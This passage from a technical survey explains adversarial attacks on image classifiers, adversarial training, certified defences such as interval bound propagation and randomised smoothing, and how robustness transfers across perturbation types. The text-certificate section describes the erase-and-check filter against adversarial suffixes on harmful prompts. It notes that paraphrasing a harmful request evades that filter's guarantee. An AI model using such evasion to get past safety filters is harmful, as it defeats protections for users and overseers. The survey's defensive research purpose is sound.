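For larger networks, researchers can at least compare PGD with a stronger attack. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) does this for CIFAR10 models trained on adversarial images to imitate the output probabilities of a robust "teacher" model. With the better of two teachers, accuracy averaged 54.97% under 20 steps of PGD and 50.59% under AutoAttack. The PGD test therefore overstated robustness by at least four percentage points, and AutoAttack may have missed failures too.

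### From training images to new ones

If the search were perfect and the training loss zero, the model would be safe around every training image, but an attacker will usually start from a different image.

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that robust learning can need significantly more examples than ordinary learning, even for a simple data distribution. The result holds for every training algorithm and type of model. Experiments on standard image datasets showed a similar difference.

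A linear classifier shows where the extra demand comes from. Suppose each input has 10,000 coordinates and a label y of +1 or −1, and each coordinate equals y plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5. The learner multiplies each training input by its label and averages the results to get the weights. A single training example is enough for ordinary accuracy. The margin on a new input then averages 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier gets fewer than one in 10,000 inputs wrong.

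An attacker who can change every coordinate by up to 0.5 can lower the margin by 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights, as with the linear classifiers discussed earlier. After training on one example, the weights are mostly noise, with an average magnitude of about 4.1, so the attacker can lower the margin by about 20,300 and flip almost every prediction. After ten examples, the average magnitude is down to 1.5, and the attacker succeeds on only about 0.5% of inputs. The noise in the weights largely cancels out on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can choose the change to each coordinate so that all of the noise lowers the margin.

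Some of the additional examples can be unlabelled. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split robust risk into one part that measures whether predictions are correct on clean inputs and another that measures whether perturbation changes them. The second part doesn't depend on labels, so a learner can reduce it with unlabelled images. With enough of these images, robust learning in their theoretical model became almost as easy as ordinary learning.

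### Robust overfitting

Deep networks usually do better on test images, or at least no worse, when trained for longer. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training, continued past a certain point, makes networks worse at classifying attacked test images. When they repeated the CIFAR10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, the error on test images under ten-step PGD reached a low of 43.2% shortly after a scheduled cut in the learning rate at epoch 100, then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training. The loss on attacked training images kept falling throughout.

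The same thing happened on every dataset tested. On ImageNet, robust test error rose from 62.7% to 85.5% for an ℓ∞ ball and from 63.0% to 94.8% for an ℓ2 ball. This failure differs from the collapse of single-step training, since it also occurs when both training and testing use PGD.

Rice and colleagues compared many remedies, and none worked better on its own than stopping early. Early stopping also accounted for much of the apparent progress from newer methods. TRADES, a newer method that balances clean accuracy against robustness, had a reported robust error of 43.4%. Rice and colleagues matched this with plain PGD training, which had an error of 43.2% when they stopped it at its best point. They chose that point using the test images, so 43.2% slightly understates the error.

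With very little data, adversarial training can do worse than ordinary training against the same attack used in training. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) reports an experiment with 20 images from Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds, and an attack that alters the lighting. The average error rate under this attack was 33.5% after adversarial training and 29.1% after ordinary training, with early stopping in both cases. Adversarial training did better than ordinary training with larger samples.

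### What theorems say about adversarial training

In 2021 almost no theory could predict any of this. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, wrote that "no formal guarantees are known" about how adversarial training generalises. Nobody knew whether the trained model would resist future perturbations from U(x), or even those that PGD would choose on new images. Their theorems concern other, more elaborate learning methods.

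Guarantees now exist for an idealised form of adversarial training. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, study a learner who may pick any classifier whatsoever, with no fixed network design, and who finds the exact optimum for the training data. They bound how far this classifier's robust risk on new data can exceed the lowest possible robust risk. For data with d ≥ 3 dimensions and a finite third moment (a limit on how often extreme values occur), the expected excess is at most a constant times

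$$n^{-1/d}$$

where n is the number of training examples. Halving the bound therefore takes 2^d times as many examples. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, which makes the factor about 10^236. A second version of the bound depends on the dimension of the set where the data actually lie, which may be much lower. If that dimension were around 20, the factor would be about a million, still a great deal of data for a modest gain.

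Kim and Kwon also prove central limit theorems for the lowest robust risk attainable on a sample. As the sample size n grows, the random fluctuations in this risk become Gaussian and shrink in proportion to 1/√n. In one theorem, the fluctuations are around the average over samples, which may differ from the true risk. In the other, they are around the true risk, but the data must first be blurred with noise. Both theorems require a related optimisation problem to have a unique solution, which Kim and Kwon establish for two classes under further conditions.

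None of these results applies to the ordinary ball, because its sharp edge can make the optimal robust risk jump. Kim and Kwon give an example with three equally common classes, each a single point in the plane: (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). In an ℓ1 ball of radius 1, an attacker can move all three points to the origin, where no classifier can do better than guessing, so the robust risk is 2/3. If the third point starts even slightly further left, it can no longer reach the origin, so the attacker can confuse only the first two classes and the risk drops to 1/3. A very small error in the sample can therefore lead to a very different estimate of the risk.

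To avoid such jumps, they replace the ball with a penalty on each move the attacker makes, for example (distance/ε)². A successful attack is worth at most 1 in their model, so the attacker gains nothing by moving further than ε, and even shorter moves are penalised, which they would not be inside the ball. This attacker is weaker than the usual one, so a low risk against it does not imply a low risk against an attacker limited only by the ball. The theorems also assume that the learner has found the exact optimum, which leaves out the search gap and anything else specific to training a neural network.

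*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on the generalisation gap for functions that overfit noisy labels. The bound uses the Lipschitz constant, which is the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Suppose the label noise has a variance of 0.25, the function fits the training labels perfectly, and an attacker can change its output by at most 0.1. The robust squared loss is then at most 0.01 on the training data but at least 0.25 on new data.

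More and colleagues also show that a function that overfits in this way needs an L that grows at least in proportion to n^(1/d). This requirement is very weak for images, since n^(1/d) is only about 1.014 for the 60,000 training images of MNIST.

Lee and Chung come closer to practice by analysing gradient descent on a two-layer network. Each of their examples consists of several patches, one carrying a signal and the others random noise. Most examples carry a signal that the network can represent. A few carry a different signal that the setup prevents the network from using.

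Without these unlearnable examples, adversarial training drives robust test error towards zero. With just a few of them, the lower bound on robust test error approaches one half, the error rate of random guessing, even for test examples that carry only the learnable signal. Once the network has learned that signal, most of the remaining loss comes from the unlearnable examples, and gradient descent reduces it by memorising their random noise. An attacker can then add the memorised noise to a new input and outweigh the real signal. In simulations of this setup, robust accuracy reached 100% on the training data but collapsed on the test data.

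The theorem needs the number of dimensions to be at least roughly the square of the number of examples. It also lets the attacker alter only the patch that carries the signal during training, but every patch at test time. Lee and Chung treat this restriction as an idealisation that makes the failure more striking. But it also means that training never searched for attacks on the other patches, so the result mixes a search gap with a generalisation gap.

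Their experiments on CIFAR10 provide separate evidence that hard examples drive robust overfitting. They trained 60 networks of one mid-sized design, using six training methods, and found 5,217 of the 50,000 training images that every network got wrong. For a larger design the number was 1,559. When they put more of these images into the training set, the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images widened. When they trained networks with a teacher that was confident about the hard images, robust test accuracy ended an average of 7.23 percentage points below its peak, compared with 0.53 points for a teacher that was unsure about them.

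## How do certified defences come to have a definite class?

A certified defence starts from a perturbation set and computes an upper bound on the loss that any perturbation in the set could cause. This bound may be higher than the true worst loss, which PGD can only underestimate. If the correct label still scores highest under the bound, no attack within the set can succeed.

A certified defence has a definite class of attacks because its designers specify that class in the calculation that produces the guarantee. Montasser and colleagues note that some certified methods need an explicit description of the class only during training, while randomised smoothing also needs one whenever the model classifies an input. Adversarial training uses the class only through an attack program.

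### Pushing a box through the network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) tracks the lowest and highest values each neuron could take. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, used it to train larger networks than earlier certified methods had managed.

1. Describe the ℓ∞ ball as a box, with the image as its centre μ and a radius r of ε in every coordinate.
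2. At a linear layer with weights W and biases b, compute a new centre Wμ + b and a new radius |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights.
3. At a ReLU, apply the function to both ends of each neuron's range.
4. At the output, take the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class. If the correct class still wins, the image has a certificate.

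For example, a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons, h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), classifies an input correctly whenever the margin h₁ − h₂ is positive. Suppose the input is (0.6, 0.4) and an attack can change each coordinate by up to 0.1. The sum x₁ + x₂ starts at 1.0 and can change by up to 0.2, so h₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The difference x₁ − x₂ starts at 0.2 and can also change by up to 0.2, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.4. The margin is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so no attack within this limit can cause a misclassification.

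The true minimum is 0.6. IBP's bound is lower because it combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, which occur at different inputs (x₁ = 0.5 and x₁ = 0.7). The boxes contain each neuron's range but not which inputs produce which values. For a general radius ε, the IBP bound is 0.8 − 4ε and the true minimum is 0.8 − 2ε. IBP can therefore certify this input only for radii below 0.2, although the network is safe for any radius below 0.4.

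The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice, so it is practical to use throughout training. Gowal and colleagues trained on a mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss at the worst-case scores from step 4, raising ε gradually from zero. They found that networks adapt until the loose bound becomes fairly tight. The network in the example could adapt in the same way, to one with a single hidden neuron, max(0, x₂), and a margin of twice that neuron's value. This network gives identical answers wherever x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ 0, and its IBP bound is exact.

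### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. For an image x, g predicts the class that f returns most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved how far an attacker can move x without changing g's prediction.

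Certification begins by running f on many noisy copies of x. From the counts, one calculates a lower bound pA on the probability of the most common class and an upper bound pB on the probability of any other. The certified ℓ2 radius is then

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the two terms are about 2.33 and −2.33, and the radius is 0.25 × 4.65 ≈ 1.16. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1 could change one pixel value across its whole range, or 1,000 values by 8/255 each.

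The proof assumes the worst possible f that fits the counts. In the example, f classifies 99% of the cloud of noisy copies correctly. An attacker who changes the image moves the centre of the cloud. The worst possible f has a flat boundary at right angles to that movement, with 99% of the original cloud on the correct side. The boundary is therefore 2.33 standard deviations, or 1.16, from the image. Any shorter movement leaves more than half of the cloud on the correct side, so the vote doesn't change.

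Cohen and colleagues also proved that the radius can't be improved without knowing more about f. If the input moves any further than the radius, some classifier fits the same probabilities but changes its vote. The set these probabilities can certify is therefore exactly an ℓ2 ball, whose shape comes from the Gaussian noise. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives a general version in which different noise, including noise on discrete data, gives different guarantees. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) lists versions for changes to a limited number of pixels, for rotations and translations, and for semantic transformations, but each defence still covers only the set its designers chose.

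### What the proofs cover and leave out

An interval bound propagation (IBP) certificate is deterministic and covers every point in a box around one input. A randomized smoothing certificate covers a ball around one input, but it applies to the smoothed classifier g rather than the original classifier f. It also holds only with a stated confidence, because the probabilities it depends on can't be calculated exactly for a neural network and have to be estimated.

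More confidence or a larger radius takes more samples. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, one can be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 at σ = 0.5. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius rises to 1.91. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports that smoothing methods typically keep the rate of false certificates below 0.1%, which requires thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image.

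A certificate for one norm may guarantee almost nothing for another. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports a CIFAR10 model that classifies 70.6% of test images correctly with a certificate that no ℓ2 change of up to 36/255 will alter the prediction. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the model's accuracy was 68.8% at 2/255 but only 21.0% at 8/255. Changing all 3,072 values of an image by 8/255 produces an ℓ2 change of about 443/255, twelve times the certified radius. Small rotations also change an image by more than this radius.

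A certificate also doesn't show that the label is right. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that if a model is confidently wrong about an input, the certificate only guarantees that it gives nearby inputs the same wrong label. Certified accuracy counts only test images that the model classifies correctly, but a deployed model's inputs don't come with correct labels to check against. A CIFAR10 classifier could label a chest X-ray "frog" and certify a large radius around it. Even when the original label is right, a large enough ball around the input can contain images that should have a different label, as happened with the certified MNIST model that Tramèr and co-authors tested.

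### The price in accuracy

Ren, Zheng and colleagues judged in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (2020) that certified defences performed much worse than adversarial training. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma compared CIFAR10 networks with the same seven-layer design. They trained one adversarially, then trained a second to imitate it on attacked images while also reducing an interval bound propagation (IBP) loss.

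| ℓ∞ radius | Training | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| 2/255 | Certified | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| 8/255 | Adversarial | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| 8/255 | Certified | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The zeros are rough estimates, based on a leading verifier failing to prove any of the first ten images safe within 1,000 seconds. The networks may well be robust on many images. True robust accuracy lies between the certified figure and the AutoAttack figure. For the adversarially trained network at 2/255, it could be almost anything up to 72%. For the certified network, it is between 65.08% and 68.39% at 2/255, and the range at 8/255 is less than one percentage point wide. In exchange for this precision, clean accuracy is 9 points lower at the smaller radius and 20 points lower at the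 larger.

The best adversarially trained models reach about 75% accuracy under AutoAttack for perturbations of up to 8/255, far higher than both networks in the table. Much of that lead may come from scale, since Brau and colleagues describe a model that reached 74% by training on 300 million generated images.

Certified accuracy at 8/255 has risen only about eight percentage points in eight years, from the 32.04% that Gowal and colleagues reached in 2018 to 40.39%, the best figure Melis and colleagues list, for a network with a specialised architecture. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) compared methods by the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy that each could reach. At 8/255, plain IBP still gave some of the best combinations. The paper also found that researchers commonly tune their settings on the test images,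 which inflates the results. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images instead, every method did worse.

Certificates for ℓ2 balls have improved more. Some networks are designed so that their scores never move further, in ℓ2 distance, than the input does. Brau and colleagues explain that the gap between the top two scores, divided by √2, is then a certified radius, so certifying an input takes only one run of the network. Hu and colleagues used generated training images to help build a CIFAR10 network of this type with 92.7% clean accuracy. Its certified accuracy was 81.7% at a radius of 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255.

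On ImageNet, a version with two billion parameters reached 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at a radius of 1. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues had reported 57% and 37% at the same radius using smoothing, which has a small chance of issuing a false certificate. Removing that chance still means accepting much lower accuracy.

### Why a loose bound can train a better network

A loose bound penalises failures that don't exist, which is a reason to expect tighter bounds to produce better networks. At a radius of 0.25 in the two-neuron example, IBP gives a margin of −0.2, although the true minimum is 0.3. Training on that figure would alter a network that is already safe. Across a whole network, such penalties reduce accuracy. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, plain IBP training at 2/255 gave 67.49% clean and 55.99% certified accuracy, far below the combined method's results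 in the table.

Yet replacing IBP with tighter bounds has consistently given worse results. Melis and colleagues cite two explanations from earlier work. The first is that tighter bounds make the training loss less continuous, which makes it harder to minimise by gradient descent. The second is that IBP training, unlike training on the tighter bounds, tends to produce networks, like the one-neuron version above, on which simple bounds are accurate.

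The best recent methods keep IBP but give it less weight. Some average the IBP loss with the loss on PGD's attacks. Another uses PGD to find a point, places a smaller box around it, and passes that box through the network. These training losses are no longer upper bounds on the worst case, so a verifier has to prove robustness after training. When Melis and colleagues reduced the weight on IBP in their ImageNet-style test, clean accuracy rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but then fell sharply because the network had become too hard for the verifier to check.

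### Certificates for text

Researchers have built certificates for text by counting or listing edits. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) uses interval bound propagation to cover synonym swaps. The method represents each word as a list of numbers and draws a box around the word and up to eight near-synonyms. At full size, the boxes cover every combination of swaps, which comes to 9²⁰, or about 10¹⁹, texts for a 20-word text with eight synonyms per word. The boxes also include points that match no word, which loosens the bound.

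Xie and Alanwar also addressed long text added before a document. One certificate covers any number of copies of a passage, even if the attacker alters each copy differently, and the computation it requires does not grow with the number of copies. Another version covers every text made from a chosen set of tokens (words or pieces of words), but in their tests it gave useful bounds mainly for texts that repeat a single token. The models were small networks that process text in order and keep a fixed-size memory. With certified training on one task, models of one design kept over 80% clean accuracy in every run, while models based on Mamba, a better-known design, fell below 78% in two of three runs.

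Most large language models are transformers, which are harder to certify. Their attention layers multiply parts of the input by each other, so there is no fixed limit on how much a small change can grow. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional image models. They describe a method by Abad Rocamora and co-authors that certifies non-transformer text classifiers against a number of edits, measured by Levenshtein distance, which counts insertions, deletions and substitutions. Deleting a token counts as one edit, and appending a 20-token suffix counts as 20.

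A separate filter can protect against adversarial suffixes without any proof about the language model. In an approach called erase-and-check, the filter checks a prompt and every version with up to, say, 20 tokens removed from the end, and blocks the prompt if any version looks harmful. If the filter recognises a harmful request without a suffix, adding up to 20 tokens can't get the request through, because one of the shortened versions is the original request. The guarantee covers only requests that the filter already recognises as harmful, and the extra checks make it more likely to block harmless prompts.

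A certificate for a language model can concern something other than wording. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to a language model that detects intrusions, and both the noise and the guarantee concern measured features of network traffic. Robustness to a fixed set of attacks exceeded certified accuracy in every test, by up to 30 percentage points.

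None of these certificates guarantees much about paraphrase. An attacker who rewrites a harmful request changes the text that erase-and-check relies on recognising, and may change the word order as well as the words. Raising the number of permitted edits doesn't solve the problem, because ten substitutions can turn any ten-token request into any other. A certificate for ten edits would therefore require the classifier to give every ten-token request the same label. A useful certificate for paraphrase would need to cover a set of inputs defined by meaning, and nobody has a definition that a verifier can use.

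### Do certificates answer a useful question?

*Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) states the main objection in its title. As Gilmer and colleagues argued, few real attackers stay inside a small ball around an existing image. For a chatbot, a proof that covers only a few edits is even less relevant to the attacks developers worry about.

Defenders of certificates reply that the alternatives support weaker claims. Cohen and colleagues argue that an empirical test usually shows only that a specific attack failed to find an adversarial example. A valid certificate rules out every successful attack within its set, so later attacks in that set can't overturn it. Brau and colleagues note that their analysis doesn't depend on whether a change is deliberate, so a certificate can also show that a limited amount of sensor error won't change a prediction.

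A certificate's mathematical proof does not automatically cover the software that computes it. Certificates usually assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their numbers. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and co-authors found exploitable errors in the reference code for a certified defence called GloRo. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though attacks found adversarial examples within that distance. Another error can arise when estimating how strongly a layer can amplify a change. A common method approaches the true value from below, so stopping early underestimates the amplification and makes the certified radius too large. Methods that approach the value from above avoid this error.

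## How far does image robustness carry over to other kinds of perturbation?

An adversarially trained network may also resist attacks it was not trained on. To find out how often this happens, researchers train networks on one kind of perturbation and attack them with others.

Some robustness is guaranteed to carry over because the ℓp balls overlap. A change's ℓ∞ size is never larger than its ℓ1 size, so a network that resists every ℓ∞ change of up to 4/255 also resists every ℓ1 change of up to 4/255. But ℓ1 attacks on CIFAR10 may use a total of 2,000/255, which is 500 times as much. A network that resists every ℓ1 change of that size is guaranteed to resist ℓ∞ changes of only up to 0.65/255, because changing all 3,072 values in an image by more than that would exceed the ℓ1 limit. The usual ℓ∞ attacks are at least six times larger. Any robustness beyond these small overlaps depends on what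 the network happened to learn.

### Measuring robustness to unforeseen attacks

*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* compared ResNet-50 image classifiers on 100 ImageNet categories. Besides the three ℓp balls, it covered elastic changes, which warp the image smoothly, and JPEG changes, which alter the frequency values that the JPEG format stores in place of pixels. It tested six or seven sizes of each, for a total of 32 attacks. ℓ2 training gave slightly lower accuracy than ℓ∞ training against ℓ∞ attacks, but higher accuracy against every other kind. Training on large elastic warps improved accuracy against large warps but reduced it against every other kind of attack.

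The sizes of the attacks affect such comparisons, since a kind of attack looks harmless if the evaluator tries only small versions of it. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, therefore proposed a score that combines six sizes, called unforeseen adversarial robustness (UAR):

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}$$

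The numerator is the sum of the model's accuracies under attack A at each size. The denominator is the sum of the best accuracies that networks trained against A reached at the same sizes. A score of 100 therefore means that the model does as well as if its developers had known about the attack. For elastic changes, the six values in the denominator are 85.9, 83.2, 78.1, 75.6, 57.0 and 22.5, which add up to 402.3. A model that scored 80, 70, 50, 30, 10 and 0 would total 240, for a UAR of about 60.

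Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks and averaged the UAR over six attacks not used in ℓ∞ or ℓ2 training: ℓ1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor noise. The fog and snow attacks add simulated weather to the image, optimised to mislead the network. Gabor noise is a pattern of small striped patches. The sizes in the table are on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | UAR against ℓ∞ | UAR against ℓ2 | Mean UAR, six held-out attacks |
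|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, size 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, size 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, size 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, size 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| ℓ∞, size 8, and ℓ2, size 2,400 | 76.5% | 80.0 | 87.3 | 50.8 |

Adversarial training clearly helps against attacks not used in training. ℓ2 training raised the mean score from 14.0 to 50.7, with substantial gains on every held-out attack except fog. But a large gap remains, because networks trained on a given attack score above 80 against it, and often above 90. Training on both balls at once took twice the computation of ℓ2 training and added almost no robustness.

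Training against larger attacks of one kind can also make a network less robust to other kinds. As the size of the ℓ∞ attacks used in training rose from 4 to 32, the UAR against ℓ∞ attacks rose by 16 points, while the mean UAR against held-out attacks fell by more than 10. An evaluator who tested only ℓ∞ attacks would have recorded an improvement. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), gives the example of ℓ1 attacks, against which ℓ∞ training first helps and then hurts. Likewise, when the size of the elastic attacks used in training rose from 2 to 8, the UAR against elastic attacks rose from 68 to 91, but the UAR against ℓ∞ attacks fell from 37 to 31.

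### Eight more varied attacks

Kang and colleagues called their test suite ImageNet-UA. A later version of the paper, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019, revised 2023), expanded the suite to nineteen attacks outside the ℓp balls. Each attack has adjustable numbers, such as the brightness of every snowflake, and PGD searches for the most harmful values within a limit. The perturbation set is therefore defined as precisely as an ℓp ball, even though the perturbations look nothing like small pixel noise.

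The main score is the average accuracy under eight of these attacks, each at a medium strength that leaves the image recognisable. Three ResNet-50 networks, tested on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, scored as follows.

| Attack | Ordinary training | ℓ∞ training (8/255) | ℓ2 training (size 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 0.0% | 6.9% | 39.7% |
| Wood (overlaid rings) | 6.3% | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Snow | 0.1% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
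| Glitch (shifted colour bars) | 0.4% | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| Elastic | 4.4% | 11.8% | 11.9% |
| Pixelation | 0.3% | 5.2% | 9.7% |
| Gabor noise | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Kaleidoscope (coloured polygons) | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Average | 1.6% | 10.0% | 13.9% |

Robustness to small pixel changes carries over partly to rings, snow and colour shifts, and hardly at all to Gabor noise or coloured polygons. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training as the stronger baseline because its average accuracy across eight attacks is higher. But that lead comes entirely from the JPEG attack. Over the other seven, the ℓ∞ network averages 10.4% and the ℓ2 network 10.2%.

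Some networks did well without adversarial training. DINOv2, a large network trained on unlabelled images, had the highest average accuracy in the comparison, at 27.7%. A vision transformer trained against ℓ∞ changes came close, with 25.8%, but the two resisted different attacks. DINOv2 scored 46.2% against the kaleidoscope attack and 14.3% against JPEG, while the transformer scored 8.1% and 52.6% respectively. An attacker who knew which network was in use would choose the attack it resisted less well. Averages over attacks therefore overstate security. Union accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every attack in a set, is a better measure.

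### Training on several kinds at once

If the developer knows which kinds of attack to expect, adversarial training can include all of them. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, tested two ways of doing this. Both run a separate search for each kind on every image. The "avg" scheme trains on all the resulting images and minimises their average loss, and the "max" scheme trains only on whichever image has the highest loss. On CIFAR10, with ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255 and ℓ1 changes of up to 2,000/255, they measured these accuracies:

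| Training | Clean | Under ℓ∞ | Under ℓ1 | Under both (union) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both, "avg" | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Both, "max" | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Training against ℓ1 perturbations gives considerable ℓ∞ robustness, but ℓ∞ training gives little ℓ1 robustness. Joint training achieved the best union accuracy, though its accuracy was about five points lower under ℓ∞ and four points lower under ℓ1 than that of networks trained against each perturbation alone. Clean accuracy barely changed. If one network could match both specialised networks, its union accuracy could be as high as 66.2%. The computation needed for joint training also grows in proportion to the number of perturbation types.

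The result was worse on MNIST, where Tramèr and Boneh trained against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes together. Networks trained against only one type of change reached 91.1%, 78.5% and 71.8% accuracy against that type, but the best jointly trained network correctly classified only 52.4% of images under all three attacks. Part of the reason was gradient masking. Networks trained against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3 learn a first layer that responds strongly only to pixels brighter than about 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black, so an ℓ∞ attacker can't push them over this threshold. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can do so by concentrating the change in a few pixels, but can't use the gradient below the threshold to work out which pixels to choose.

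A network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks appeared to resist ℓ2 attacks, with 78.1% accuracy under PGD, but an attack that doesn't use gradients reduced its accuracy to 14.0%. The jointly trained networks learned the same threshold as this network because it reduced the loss measured during training.

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, argued that separate searches are too narrow, because each one ignores the parts of the union that lie outside its own ball. Their method, multi steepest descent, combines the searches:

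1. From the current perturbation, take one step for each norm in the direction that raises the loss fastest under that norm.
2. Pull each result back into its own ball.
3. Keep whichever candidate has the highest loss and continue from there.

The search can begin by changing a few pixels a lot and end by changing all of them a little. Training with this search gave a union accuracy of 47.0% against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks on CIFAR10, compared with 40.6% for the simpler schemes. On MNIST it gave 58.4%, compared with 42.1% for the best earlier method that Maini and colleagues tested. Tramèr and Boneh reported 52.4% for joint training on MNIST under the same perturbation limits, so differences in training runs and attacks alone can change the result by about ten points.

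Union accuracy still doesn't account for attackers who combine kinds of perturbation. Tramèr and Boneh applied a rotation and shift followed by ℓ∞ noise, scaling both down to share a single budget. For a network trained on both kinds, accuracy on MNIST fell from 83.8% under the separate attacks to 62.6% under the mixture. On CIFAR10 it fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise helped the attacker much less, lowering accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. Against a linear classifier, mixing these two kinds of noise wouldn't help at all, because the mixture's effect is a weighted average of the effects of two full-size perturbations, and one of those must be at least as harmful as the average.

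### Two classes that no classifier can resist together

Tramèr and Boneh proved that better training can't remove these trade-offs in a simple data model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₀, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, and each is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η is a constant divided by √d.

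Suppose d = 10,000, η = 0.03 and p = 0.95. A classifier that uses only x₀ is right 95% of the time. A classifier that adds up the weak features is right about 99.9% of the time, because their sum averages 300 in the direction of the label with a standard deviation of 100.

The classifier that uses x₀ resists an ℓ∞ attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 (2η), because that change can't alter the sign of x₀. The same attacker can fool the classifier that uses the sum by shifting the sum by 600, from 300 to −300. An ℓ1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can fool the first classifier by flipping x₀ from 1 to −1, but can't fool the second because it can shift the sum by only 2.

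The theorem states that no classifier can do better by combining the features. For ℓ∞ changes of up to 2η and ℓ1 changes of up to 2, the average of the two error rates is at least 1/2, which is what a classifier that ignores its input would get. The proof needs only one attack of each kind:

1. The ℓ∞ attacker subtracts 2yη from every weak feature. The weak features now look exactly like those of the opposite label, while x₀ is unchanged.
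2. The ℓ1 attacker flips x₀ and leaves the weak features alone.
3. Consider inputs whose x₀ comes from the positive label and whose weak features come from the negative label. The ℓ∞ attacker produces them from positive examples, and the ℓ1 attacker produces them from negative examples.
4. The classifier can't tell which attacker produced such an input. Every time it answers "positive", it is right about the first source and wrong about the second. The same holds for the opposite combination, so its accuracies under the two attacks add up to exactly 1.

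The proof holds for any type of classifier, training method or amount of data. It requires equally likely labels, a strong feature that is independent of the weak ones given the label, and perturbation budgets large enough to disguise each group of features completely. A second theorem gives nearly the same result for ℓ∞ noise and small image shifts, which can hide the strong feature among the weak ones.

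Tramèr and Boneh caution that their distributions are much simpler than real data. In their model, attackers starting from opposite labels can reach identical inputs, so a person couldn't recover the original label either, whereas people still classify photographs correctly after small changes. The CIFAR10 network with 61.1% union accuracy also shows that the two kinds of robustness aren't mutually exclusive on that dataset, at least at those perturbation sizes. Still, the theorem shows that having separate networks robust to each part of a union doesn't guarantee that one network can be robust to the whole union.

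### Training against a learned distance

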